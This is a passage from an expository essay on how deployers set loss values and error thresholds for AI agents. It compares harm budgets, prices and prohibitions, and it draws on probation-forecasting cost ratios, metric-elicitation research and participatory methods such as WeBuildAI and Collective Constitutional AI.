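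Wang and colleagues also prove that when an irreversible loss is large enough, an agent should skip the check and decline to act, because checks are fallible and even a reassuring one would leave too much risk. Suppose the stored address has a 10 percent chance of being wrong and a check gives the right answer 90 percent of the time. After a reassuring check, the chance that the address is wrong is still about 1.2 percent. If sending the parcel to the wrong place is more than 82 times as bad as not sending it, the agent should decline to send it, whatever a check would show.

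### The price inside a cap

An economist will object that a cap implies an unstated price. Suppose an agent handles a million requests a month and its harm budget allows 100 data leaks. Human reviewers could halve the leaks by checking 20,000 more requests at 5 dollars each. That would cost 100,000 dollars, or 2,000 dollars for each of the 50 leaks prevented. A deployer who knows this and keeps the cap at 100 is acting as if preventing a leak were worth less than 2,000 dollars.

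A stricter cap implies a higher price. Suppose that each further halving also takes 20,000 reviews:

| Leaks allowed a month | Extra reviews | Price implied by stopping there |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | under $2,000 |
| 50 | 20,000 | $2,000 to $4,000 |
| 25 | 40,000 | $4,000 to $8,000 |

The calculation is sound within its limits, and a deployer should do it before claiming that privacy has no price. Tetlock's experiments suggest why a deployer might prefer not to. Saying "We value your medical records at 1,900 dollars each" would cause an uproar, while "fewer than one leak in 10,000 requests" reads like a technical standard, although both could lead to the same number of leaks.

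But a cap and a price lead to the same number of leaks only while circumstances stay the same. If the cost of a review falls from 5 dollars to 1, a deployer who values each leak at 1,900 dollars should buy another 60,000 reviews, which would cut the leaks from 100 to about 12, while a deployer with a cap of 100 has no reason to buy any more. If reviews become ten times as expensive and leaks start to rise, a deployer with the cap must keep paying, whatever each prevented leak costs. The price implied by the cap therefore rises and falls with the cost of prevention, which is hard to defend if the harm to each person hasn't changed. Reviews may also harm privacy, since each one shows a private conversation to another member of staff, so refusing to buy them doesn't necessarily imply a low value for privacy.

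Defenders of caps can say a cap expresses a right. Abbas and colleagues describe their budgets as "side constraints, not as prices", borrowing a term the philosopher Robert Nozick used for limits on what we may do to people in pursuit of our goals. A cap of 100 violations a month makes more sense as a right to a certain standard of care, since a right that permits violations looks odd. Pedestrians similarly have a right to have drivers keep to the speed limit, which doesn't guarantee that nobody will be hit. A person whose data leaked would then still have a claim to a remedy, even if the deployer had stayed within that month's budget.

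A cap can also control who bears the risk. Suppose 70 of the 100 leaks affect the 100,000 requests written in a minority language. Those users face a risk of 7 in 10,000 per request, while everyone else faces 1 in 30,000. If each leak is priced at 2,000 dollars, reviewers will work wherever leaks are cheapest to prevent, which may be among the users who are already safest. Abbas and colleagues require the budget to hold separately for each affected group, so leaks in the minority-language requests would have to fall from 70 to 10. They also require it to hold for both low-value and high-value requests. A deployer could instead use a price that rises with a person's existing risk, but that would be a roundabout way of writing the same rule.

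The remaining argument for a cap, that nobody knows the right price, is weaker than it looks. A deployer who doesn't know whether a leak costs $500 or $50,000 also doesn't know whether to cap leaks at 100 or 5. Martin Weitzman's "Prices vs. Quantities" (1974) shows in a simple model that uncertainty about the harm doesn't by itself favour a cap. A cap does better when the cost of prevention is also uncertain and the damage from one more leak rises faster than the cost of preventing one more. Damage to trust could rise that way if customers forgive a few leaks and then leave in large numbers, but this is less plausible for leaks that each embarrass one person. Sometimes, though, a deployer has a better basis for setting a rate than a price. If human clerks leaked one file in 20,000, the deployer can hold the agent to that rate without anyone agreeing on what a leak costs.

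Budgets fail when nobody can count the harm. If an agent handles n checked requests without a leak, the deployer can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Verifying a budget of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes 30,000 checked requests without a leak, and verifying a budget of 1 in 10 million takes 30 million. An insult to someone's dignity may never appear in the count, since most people don't report one. A budget set per request, as in RADE, also permits more leaks as the number of requests grows. At 10 million requests a month, a budget of 1 in 10,000 permits 1,000 leaks a month.

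### Absolute prohibitions

The simplest way to avoid pricing a harm is to forbid the act that causes it, as Anthropic's constitution does in a few cases. Carson notes that banning an activity implicitly places a limitless value on what the ban protects.

Taken literally, an infinite loss value would stop an agent from doing almost anything. Any email has some tiny chance of reaching the wrong person, and a tiny chance of an infinite loss is still an infinite expected loss. A prohibition therefore has to apply either to acts that the agent can recognise, such as publishing a patient's file, or to risks above some probability. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith point out a problem with probability thresholds in "Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty" (2006). Suppose an agent may never take an action with more than a 1 percent chance of destroying someone's only copy of their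 records. It could still make 100 deletions that each have a 0.5 percent chance of doing so, and if the risks are independent, the chance of destroying at least one person's records would be 39 percent. Limiting the total risk avoids this but turns the prohibition into a harm budget, because whether the hundredth deletion is permitted then depends on the other 99.

Prohibitions on recognisable acts work better, and nobody can argue the agent out of them, as they can with prices and budgets. A scammer who persuades an agent that a disclosure is worth a million dollars will defeat a price of 2,000 dollars a leak, but not a rule against disclosing the file. Prohibitions suit acts that are seriously harmful, have few legitimate uses and can be avoided with little loss. "Never delete the only copy without a person's approval" meets these conditions, but "Never disclose personal data" would force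 the agent to withhold an unconscious patient's allergies from an ambulance crew. If the deployer adds an exception for emergencies, the agent has to judge how likely an emergency is and how bad a mistake would be, so it needs loss values again.

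## Eliciting a cost ratio from decision-makers

Someone has to supply the loss values an agent needs, but most people who make decisions about risk have never stated one. A fraud manager may be sure that a missed fraud is worse than a wrongly frozen account but not know whether it is 5 or 50 times as bad. Elicitation is a structured procedure for getting people to state or reveal such trade-offs.

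### Four ways to ask

Four kinds of question can each produce a cost ratio. The table shows how someone who thinks a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm should answer them.

| Method | Question | Answer that implies a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | How many times as bad as a false alarm is a miss? | 10 |
| Gamble | Would you rather have one certain false alarm or a chance q of a miss? | No preference when q is 10% |
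| Action threshold | How likely must the problem be before you would act? | 9.1% |
| Comparison of error tables | Which of these two sets of mistakes is better? | A series of choices that narrows to a range around 10 |

The direct question takes a minute, but people tend to answer it with a round number that they have never had to use.

The gamble makes the person consider probabilities. If they have no preference between a certain false alarm and a chance q of a miss, then c_FP = q × c_FN, and the ratio c_FN/c_FP is 1/q. But people often treat small probabilities as larger than they are. If a manager's true ratio is 10 but a 5 percent chance feels like 10 percent, the manager will have no preference when q is 5 percent, and the formula will give 20. Many people also dislike a certain loss so much that they will take a bad gamble to avoid it, which lowers the estimate.

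Asking for an action threshold suits clinicians, who decide every day whether a disease is likely enough to treat. But when thresholds are low, a small difference between them changes the implied cost ratio a great deal. Treating at 2 percent implies a ratio of 49 and treating at 1 percent implies a ratio of 99, so a doctor who says "one or two percent" leaves the ratio uncertain by a factor of about two.

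Comparing error tables takes longer, but the person doesn't have to produce a number. A probation department in Philadelphia arrived at a similar method after a direct question failed.

### Ten to one in Philadelphia

Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department supervised about 50,000 people in the 2000s, most of whom saw an officer once a month. In 2005 the department asked the University of Pennsylvania to forecast which of them would be charged with murder or attempted murder within two years, so that it could supervise those people more closely and give them more help. *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees* (Berk, Sherman and colleagues, 2009) describes how the researchers obtained a cost ratio from the department.

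In several conversations, officials said that failing to identify a future murderer would be a very serious error. False alarms didn't trouble them much, because they would mainly mean providing extra services. Those services might be a good idea anyway, since the people identified were also likely to commit other serious crimes. "When pushed to quantify" these views, the officials broadly agreed on a cost ratio of 10 to 1, counting a missed murderer as ten times as bad as a false alarm.

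The researchers used a random forest, a model that combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees. They adjusted the mix of cases used to train each tree until the model made about 10 false alarms for every miss. On 30,000 past cases it made 1,764 false alarms and 185 misses, a ratio of 9.5. It correctly identified 137 of the 322 people who were charged, so there were nearly 13 false alarms for each correct identification. The officials had no misgivings about the results at ratios anywhere from 7 to 12, so their answer of 10 was in effect a range.

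*Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending* (Barnes and Hyatt, 2012) describes a second project, which produced a forecast for every new case. The model classified people as high risk if it predicted that they would commit a serious offence (murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery or a sexual crime) within two years. The leaders' first answer was again 10, meaning they considered missing one serious offender as bad as closely supervising ten people who didn't need it.

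The model built with that ratio put far more people in the high-risk group than the department could supervise. After weeks of studying caseloads and staffing, the leaders had concluded that they could handle at most about 15 percent of cases as high risk. The researchers therefore rebuilt the model with other ratios, and the leaders looked at the resulting errors. This process produced at least 30 discarded models, as well as three that the department used in turn from 2009. The third, built in 2011, gave these results on past cases:

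| | Serious offence | No serious offence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast high risk | 7,112 | 11,700 | 18,812 |
| Forecast lower risk | 4,468 | 96,655 | 101,123 |

There were 11,700 false alarms and 4,468 misses, or about 2.6 false alarms for each miss. Barnes and Hyatt call this the final cost ratio and say the leaders considered a miss slightly more than two and a half times as costly as a false alarm.

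The staffing limit also affected how far ahead the model predicted. Over five years instead of two, actual serious offenders would have made up more than 15 percent of cases. The model could then have stayed within the limit only by making more misses than false alarms, which the leaders would not accept.

### Learning, or a limit on staff?

One interpretation is that the leaders learned from seeing the consequences of their first answer. Once false alarms filled the high-risk group, each one would take an officer's time away from someone else who might be about to commit a robbery. Discovering this is a good reason to lower the ratio. Barnes and Hyatt recommend this process to other agencies, advising them to treat the first estimate as provisional and let their leaders, rather than statisticians, decide which balance of errors is acceptable.

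However, the arithmetic suggests that the staffing limit did most of the work. The number of people flagged minus the number of actual serious offenders always equals the number of false alarms minus the number of misses. Here that difference is 18,812 − 11,580 = 7,232, so

false alarms per miss = 1 + 7,232 / misses.

Once the department had fixed how many people it could flag, only the model's accuracy could change this ratio. The model missed 4,468 serious offenders. With half as many misses, the ratio would have been 4.2, and with 6,000 it would have been 2.2, even if nobody had changed their mind about how bad each mistake was. To make 10 false alarms per miss while still flagging only 15 percent of cases, the model could have missed no more than about 710 serious offenders.

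A department with a fixed number of places can fill them without a cost ratio by ranking people by risk and taking the highest until the places run out. It needs a ratio to decide whether to ask for more places, and the leaders' original answer may have been more useful for that. With a ratio of 10, the department should closely supervise anyone with at least a 9.1 percent chance of a serious offence. If the staffing limit excluded many such people, that was an argument for a bigger budget, and recording 2.6 as the department's view of the costs would hide it.

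The same confusion could arise with an agent. If a bank's fraud team can review only 200 cases a day, the bank should record that limit separately from its cost ratio, because doubling the team would raise the limit without changing the harm done by a missed fraud.

The leaders also had to value a miss without knowing how much good a correct forecast would do. Berk and colleagues say it was still unknown whether extra services would prevent murders. Suppose that close supervision prevents one in ten of the serious crimes that would otherwise happen. Missing ten offenders would then lead, on average, to one extra serious crime. If the leaders meant that the crime itself was 10 times as bad as an unnecessary period of supervision, the right cost ratio for the decision was 1 to 1.

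Their idea of a false alarm was also narrow. Barnes and Hyatt describe it as a waste of the agency's resources, which leaves out the burden that closer supervision puts on the person who has to report more often.

### A ratio of errors is not a ratio of costs

Both Philadelphia projects treated the number of false alarms per miss as the cost ratio. But the threshold depends on how many *additional* false alarms a decision-maker would accept to avoid one more miss, and the two numbers can be very different.

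Suppose two cities are deciding which people on probation to flag, and both consider a miss 4 times as bad as a false alarm. Both should flag anyone whose risk is at least 20 percent.

| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 100, each with a 30% risk | 300, each with a 30% risk |
| People not flagged | 900, each with a 10% risk | 700, each with a 1% risk |
| Expected false alarms | 70 | 210 |
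| Expected misses | 90 | 7 |
| False alarms per miss | 0.8 | 30 |

The cities have the same values and apply them correctly, but City B makes nearly 40 times as many false alarms per miss. An outsider who inferred the cities' values from these ratios would badly misjudge both.

The difference matters for the murder forecasts. Suppose a miss costs 10 units, a false alarm costs 1 and correct decisions cost nothing. The model's 1,764 false alarms and 185 misses then cost 1,764 + 185 × 10 = 3,614 units, whereas flagging nobody would have meant 322 misses, at a cost of 3,220 units. By the officials' stated ratio, the department would have been better off without the forecasts. Using them makes sense only if a miss is at least 12.9 times as bad as a false alarm. The officials may well have believed this, although they stated a lower ratio, because they thought the extra services were worth having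 anyway.

A better way to find the marginal trade-off is to ask decision-makers to choose between two versions of a model. If the second makes 1,000 more false alarms but 200 fewer misses, someone who prefers it must think a miss is at least 5 times as bad as a false alarm. Philadelphia's discarded models would have provided many such pairs.

The number of false alarms per miss can also change even if the model stays the same. Durham Constabulary, an English police force, worked with Barnes on a similar random forest, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), to help officers decide what to do with people after an arrest. The developers trained HART on cases from 2008 to 2012. Urwin (2016) then tested it on 14,882 cases from 2013 in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*. Urwin was the force's head of criminal justice, according to the University of Cambridge's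 *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*.

| False alarms per miss | 2008–2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| All errors about who was high risk | 2.80 | 2.18 |
| Only the most extreme errors | 2.19 | 3.07 |

The most extreme errors were forecasting high risk for someone who committed no offence and forecasting low risk for someone who committed a serious one. HART became less cautious in 2013 by the first measure and more cautious by the second. The force chose its cost ratios when the developers built the model, and those ratios stayed the same throughout, but the pattern of offending and the model's accuracy changed. HART identified 73 percent of the serious offenders in the earlier cases and 53 percent in 2013.

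Durham's original figure of 2.80 is close to Philadelphia's 2.6, but a false alarm had different consequences in the two places. In Durham, a moderate-risk forecast made a suspect eligible for Checkpoint, a programme that dealt with the offence outside court (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018, *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*). A suspect wrongly classified as high risk could therefore lose a chance to avoid prosecution, whereas in Philadelphia the result was closer supervision. Oswald and colleagues want police forces to justify any precautionary approach to misses, and a ratio borrowed from another agency would be a weak justification.

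### Halving the range

*Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) turned the comparison of error tables into a systematic procedure called metric elicitation. Because people are often inaccurate when they rate something on an absolute scale, the procedure shows a person the error tables of two versions of a model and asks which version is better. Each table has to be one that the model can achieve, since everyone would prefer a model with no errors.

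Suppose the bank has 20,000 suspicious payments whose chances of being fraudulent are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. If the agent freezes an account when the chance of fraud is above a threshold t, it lets through 20,000 × t payments. On average, a fraction t/2 of these are fraudulent, so there are 10,000 × t² misses. By the same reasoning, there are 10,000 × (1 − t)² false alarms.

The manager thinks a missed fraud is 4 times as bad as a wrongly frozen account, but has never put this into words. The best threshold is therefore 20 percent, although neither the manager nor the interviewer knows it yet. The first round uses five thresholds that divide the whole range into quarters:

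| Threshold | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 0 |
| 25% | 5,625 | 625 |
| 50% | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 75% | 625 | 5,625 |
| 100% | 0 | 10,000 |

The manager compares each row with the next, which takes four questions. Moving from 0 to 25 percent avoids 4,375 false alarms and adds 625 misses, or 7 false alarms avoided for each extra miss. The manager thinks a miss is 4 times as bad as a false alarm, so he or she prefers 25 percent to 0. Moving from 25 to 50 percent avoids only 1.7 false alarms for each extra miss, so the manager prefers to stay at 25 percent. The later moves avoid even fewer false alarms for each extra miss.

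The manager's preferences therefore rise to a peak at 25 percent and then fall. The best threshold must lie between the two neighbouring thresholds, 0 and 50 percent, so the procedure discards everything above 50 percent. It then divides the remaining range into quarters, and the manager answers four more questions.

| Round | Thresholds compared | Preferred | Range that remains | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
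| 1 | 0, 25, 50, 75, 100% | 25% | 0–50% | at least 1 |
| 2 | 0, 12.5, 25, 37.5, 50% | 25% | 12.5–37.5% | 1.7–7 |
| 3 | 12.5, 18.8, 25, 31.3, 37.5% | 18.8% | 12.5–25% | 3–7 |
| 4 | 12.5, 15.6, 18.8, 21.9, 25% | 18.8% | 15.6–21.9% | 3.6–5.4 |
| 5 | 15.6, 17.2, 18.8, 20.3, 21.9% | 20.3% | 18.8–21.9% | 3.6–4.3 |

After 20 questions, the interviewer knows that the ratio is between 3.6 and 4.3. Each further round would halve the range of thresholds again. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method can reach a given precision with fewer questions, except by a constant factor.

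People make mistakes, especially in the later rounds. In the fifth round, the manager chooses between 6,602 false alarms with 352 misses and 6,350 false alarms with 413 misses. With a ratio of 4, the total losses differ by less than 0.1 percent, so the answer is close to random. Hiranandani and colleagues allow for wrong answers when two tables are almost equally good. In their analysis, the bound on the resulting error in the weights grows with the square root of the margin within which people make mistakes. Halving that margin reduces this part of the bound by only about 30 percent, and extra rounds don't reduce it.

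Their guarantee doesn't cover careless mistakes in comparing tables that differ a lot. If the manager misread the first set of tables and preferred 50 percent to 25 percent, the procedure would keep the range from 25 to 75 percent and could never reach 20 percent. Even if every later answer were right, it would end with a ratio of about 2.8. An interviewer should suspect such a mistake when the search finishes right at the edge of an earlier range.

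### Whether people can answer the questions

The 2019 paper tested the procedure on simulated people with known preferences. *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) tried it with ten real people. The participants were in their twenties, and half said they knew nothing about healthcare. All ten compared versions of a model for diagnosing breast cancer, using flow charts and bar charts that showed the results per 100 patients.

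The answers implied that missing a cancer was between 1.8 and 31 times as bad as a false alarm. Six of the ten participants had ratios of 6 or 7, two had ratios of about 2, and two had ratios of 31. Each participant then made 15 more choices between randomly selected pairs. The inferred ratio predicted 73 percent of these choices for one participant and at least 87 percent for each of the others.

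This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because many random comparisons are easy. In the bank example, suppose a manager's true ratio is 7 but the procedure estimates it as 2. If the thresholds in each pair are chosen at random, the wrong ratio will still predict about 81 percent of the manager's choices. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they had no other method to compare theirs with, and suggest using people's own guesses as a baseline in future.

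In interviews afterwards, all ten participants knew which mistake was worse, but none could say with full confidence how many times worse. They agreed that comparing two tables was easier than putting a number on the costs. This supports the case against relying on a direct question, though an easier question doesn't necessarily produce a more accurate answer.

Participants also said it would have helped to have a description of what each mistake would mean for a patient. They had been choosing between numbers of errors without being told about the financial or emotional consequences. Two participants with the same values could therefore have given different answers if one imagined a false alarm as a quick second scan and the other imagined weeks of fear.

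*How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) deals with models that can give several possible answers when they are unsure. It proposes showing people results from typical scenarios, because arbitrary tables of numbers may be unrealistic. The same idea could help a bank find out how much its manager dislikes an agent asking customers unnecessary questions. The manager could compare a week of results from an agent that often asks with a week from one that rarely does.

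### Adding money and speed

Deployers also care about things that an error table leaves out, such as a model's running cost and response time. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) extends the procedure to include them. The method uses one kind of accuracy as a reference and runs a separate search for the value of each of the other attributes relative to it. One search might find how much accuracy a person would give up for a faster answer, and another how much they would give up for a cheaper one.

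The method recovered the right weights almost exactly, but only with synthetic data and simulated answers. It took 120 questions with two classes and two additional features, and 200 with three of each. Stopping at the precision that Ali and colleagues used would reduce the 120 questions to 60, which is still a lot to ask of a busy manager. The method also assumes that every extra second or dollar matters equally, and that the developers know exactly how much accuracy is lost by using a faster or cheaper model.

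Bhateja and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure captures only one practitioner's preferences. A doctor might favour a fast model in order to see more patients, while a patient would rather wait for an accurate diagnosis. An employee with a deadline might choose speed and leave the firm with the consequences. Asking the practitioner more questions would only measure that person's preferences more precisely.

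They also warn that a practitioner could use the procedure to avoid responsibility, by choosing whatever is fast and cheap and then blaming the algorithm. To prevent this, they say everyone affected must be told that the numbers came from the practitioner. But they also recommend encrypting the learned values so that even authorised users can't read the exact trade-off, because a leak might cause a scandal. These recommendations conflict, since people can't properly judge a trade-off without knowing what it is.

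### Framing, anchors and checks

Whatever the method, the wording of a question can change the answer. In "The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice" (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked respondents to choose between programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. When one programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble with the same expected result. When the same programme was described by its 400 deaths, only 22 percent chose it. A fraud model that "catches 80 percent of frauds" may similarly seem better than one that "misses 20 percent", so an error table should show both figures.

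A number mentioned beforehand can also anchor people's answers. In an earlier experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 percent when it stopped at 65. An interviewer who begins with "Is a miss more than ten times as bad?" may anchor a fraud manager's answer in the same way. The figure of 10 in Philadelphia's second project could have carried over from the first, although it's also the sort of number people choose unprompted.

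The simplest check is to repeat the question on another day, with the tables in a different order and the search starting from a different range. Asking the question in another form also helps. Suppose a manager says that a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, but wouldn't freeze an account until fraud was 30 percent likely. The first answer gives a ratio of 10, and the second implies a ratio of 2.3. The interviewer should show the manager what would happen under each ratio and ask which result they can defend, because averaging the two would hide the contradiction.

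To show the consequences, the interviewer gives the manager the number of accounts the agent would freeze in a week, the staff hours this would take, and a few real cases from near the threshold. Cases are useful because people may hardly react to the difference between 352 and 413 misses, just as shoppers hardly reacted to the number of birds. If the manager then changes the ratio, the interviewer should ask whether they would change it back if they had more staff. If so, the change reflects a limit on staff capacity, and the original ratio may still be right.

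The result should be a range, since the exact trade-off doesn't always matter, as in one of Amazon's experiments. Millard (2025) compares decision curves and cost curves, two kinds of chart that show a model's performance across different thresholds or costs. If the manager's answers put the cost ratio between 4 and 12, the threshold lies between 7.7 and 20 percent, and about 2,460 of the 20,000 suspicious payments fall in that band. The bank could have the agent message the customer about those payments and start using the agent for the rest.

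## Asking affected people and combining their answers

The fraud manager whose answers put the cost ratio between 4 and 12 answered for the bank. A customer who can't pay the rent because the agent froze their account might choose a ratio below 1, while one who has lost savings to a scam might choose 40. A deployer that wants to include these views has to decide whom to ask and how to combine their answers into one threshold.

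### The case for asking

The argument for asking the people who bear an agent's errors has four premises:

1. Some of those errors harm people who neither run the agent nor profit from it.
2. The right threshold depends on how bad the errors are for them.
3. They know things about these harms that the deployer doesn't.
4. Anyone who exposes other people to a risk owes them some say in it.

In *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance*, Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues (2024) give a practical and a moral reason for consulting affected people. Consultation gives developers information that improves the system, and it is fairer to let people voice concerns about systems that may heavily affect them. The moral reason can hold without the practical one. If a bank could predict its customers' answers perfectly, it would learn nothing by asking, but fairness might still require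 it to ask.

Deployers are unlikely to predict the answers well. In *Beyond the Interface*, Mafi, Maleki and colleagues (2026) drew 269 points from interviews and focus groups about AI video surveillance. The groups they name, security staff, business owners and police, associated false alarms with legal, operational and organisational consequences. A shopper whom a guard stops for no reason would probably mention other consequences. Outsiders can also overestimate how much a false alarm matters. When Lisa Schwartz and colleagues surveyed American women about breast screening in 2000, 63 percent thought 500 or more false alarms were acceptable for each life saved.

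Affected people can have a say in the costs assigned to errors without having a veto over them. For example, a bank can reasonably ignore the harm that freezing an account does to a fraudster.

### Expertise, cost and control

Some critics doubt that ordinary people know enough to help. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between lay people and experts. Lay participants proposed and rated ways to reduce harms from AI in the media, a panel of experts (the paper's authors) estimated what each would cost, and a language model estimated how much various combinations would help. Lay participants rated their agreement with legal action against news organisations that spread fake news at 5.8 out of 7, but at least one expert considered it legally or technically unworkable.

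Lay people would have missed that obstacle, but the experts couldn't say how much weight popularity, cost and harm should each get. When Barnett and colleagues weighted the three equally, their search chose only a few cheap and popular measures, but it chose a long and varied list when harm counted most. Specialists are the right people to estimate how often an agent will err and what will happen next, but that doesn't give them special authority to judge how bad the consequences are.

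Asking people properly is also expensive. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) note in *AI and Collective Decisions* that face-to-face deliberation often has room for only 100 to 200 people, and that a citizens' assembly can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Few companies would pay that to configure a refund agent, but a bank could interview 30 customers for much less. Providers have a harder problem because one model serves many communities. Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Which Humans?* that the desire to scale may conflict with designing a system around a particular community.

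Whoever runs a consultation can also steer it by choosing the participants, the wording and the options. Participants may try to steer it too, by exaggerating. Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (*Beyond Predictions*, 2025) propose a system that learns a separate reward function for each group and then searches for a compromise, but they assume that everyone answers honestly.

The most common complaint about asking affected people is that their answers change nothing, which critics call "participation washing". Vineis and colleagues cite the related criticism that many projects collect people's preferences once and never build them into how the system operates. One remedy is a binding rule, such as the Indian law Jauhar and colleagues describe, which requires 80 percent of affected families to consent to certain acquisitions of land for private companies. A bank could make a weaker commitment, such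 as publishing its customers' answers and explaining any threshold that departs from them.

### Who gets asked

An organiser can invite volunteers, recruit a panel that matches the population by age and income, draw names by lottery, or talk to people who represent others. Volunteers tend to have free time and strong opinions. A lottery reaches quieter people, but many of those invited decline. Representatives are easy to find, but may have interests of their own.

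A representative sample of the public can include too few of the people most affected by errors. If the bank wrongly freezes the accounts of 1 percent of its customers each year, a random sample of 1,000 customers will include about ten of them. The bank would have to deliberately recruit more of them, along with fraud victims, and then weight the answers to correct for overrepresenting these groups.

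Organisations often ask the people closest to them. Philadelphia's probation department took its cost ratio from its own leaders rather than from people on probation. Mihalcea and colleagues give the example of software that helps child-welfare agencies assess risks and place children. They say that if developers don't involve caseworkers, foster families and young people in care, the resulting decisions can harm the children the system is meant to protect.

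### A food charity's algorithm

One of the most thorough attempts to let people set an algorithm's trade-offs took place at 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Its volunteers carry surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. Staff chose the recipient of each donation, often for convenience, and 20 percent of the organisations received 70 percent of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas would be fairer but could mean longer drives.

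Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, spent a year working with 23 participants to build an algorithm for a food charity. The participants came from the charity's staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations, and nearly all of them were white. The people who ate the food took no part. They generally didn't know how it reached them, and the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke on their behalf.

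Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients that differed in travel time, local poverty, weeks since the last donation and other factors. Software inferred how much weight the participant gave to each factor. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Both methods produced a set of numbers. Of the 15 participants who completed every stage, ten chose the inferred weights as the better account of their views and five chose their own rules.

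When a donation arrives, each participant's model ranks all the possible recipients. The algorithm combines the rankings by the Borda rule, under which an option ranked k-th out of m gets m − k points and the highest total wins. Participants also helped decide how much each group's votes should count. On average, they gave 46 percent of the vote to the charity's staff, 24 percent to recipient organisations, 19 percent to volunteers and 11 percent to donors. Only three members of staff took part, so each had about 15 percent, more than all the donors together.

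Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations:

| | Staff's choices | Algorithm's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Share going to the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The more even distribution is weak evidence for participation, because choosing recipients at random spread the food more evenly still. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence, since random choice didn't produce it. These results came from simulations, and Lee and colleagues had not yet put the algorithm into use. They planned to have a staff member make the final choice from a list of twelve.

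Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the process also showed them that some volunteers gave the recipients' needs just as much weight. Openness had a drawback, since one volunteer trusted the charity less after learning how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

### Public budgets and citizens' juries

Participatory value evaluation, a method that Niek Mouter, Paul Koster and Thijs Dekker developed in the Netherlands, puts people in the government's position. Participants see a list of options, the effects of each and a limit on what they can choose. In one exercise for Amsterdam's transport authority, 2,498 residents picked from 16 projects with a budget of 100 million euros. Analysts inferred from these choices how much weight people gave to effects such as safety and travel time.

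Cycling and walking projects did better under this method than in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and car projects did worse. One explanation, from Kelman, is that people may want different things from public policy than they choose when they shop. In 2020 about 30,000 people in the Netherlands used the same method to advise the government on which lockdown measures to relax while keeping the extra pressure on hospitals under a set limit. The government was free to ignore the advice. A bank could run a similar exercise by asking customers how to divide 200 case reviews a day between checking for fraud and releasing frozen accounts.

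A citizens' jury is much smaller and slower. Its members hear from experts over several days, discuss the evidence and then vote. In 2019 two juries of 18 people, in Coventry and Manchester, considered whether an AI system should be as accurate as possible or able to explain its decisions. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, they mostly favoured accuracy. For recruitment and criminal justice, they gave more weight to explanations. The jurors voted and gave reasons, but did not specify how much accuracy they would trade for an explanation. The UK's data protection regulator, which helped commission the juries, used their findings in its guidance on explaining AI decisions.

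### Public input into model behaviour

Providers have asked for views on much broader questions. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited a sample of Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). According to *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the 1,002 participants wrote 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The organisers removed duplicates and statements they considered irrelevant or offensive, which left 275.

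They then grouped participants by how they had voted, which produced two groups, and scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B).

Statements scoring above about 0.72 went into a "public constitution". Suppose group A has 700 members and group B has 300. A statement that 95 percent of A and 70 percent of B support has 87.5 percent support overall but scores only 0.67 (0.95 × 0.70), so it fails. One with 86 percent support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cautions that the process is a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the rates gives a smaller group some power to block what it dislikes, but doesn't help it obtain a protection that the larger group doesn't care about.

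Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution, whose principles the participants had set, and another on Anthropic's own, with everything else the same. About half of the ideas in the two documents overlapped, but the public's put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well as the other at mathematics and language. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it said it had added a principle about respecting disability rights that came from this research.

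However, nobody set loss values. Huang and colleagues included each principle independently and left the model to resolve conflicts between them. People can agree that an AI should be helpful and should avoid harm without agreeing on how many honest users it should refuse to stop one dangerous one. The organisers also screened out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because such people had given poor data in a pilot. The people excluded may still have to deal with a company's AI agent.

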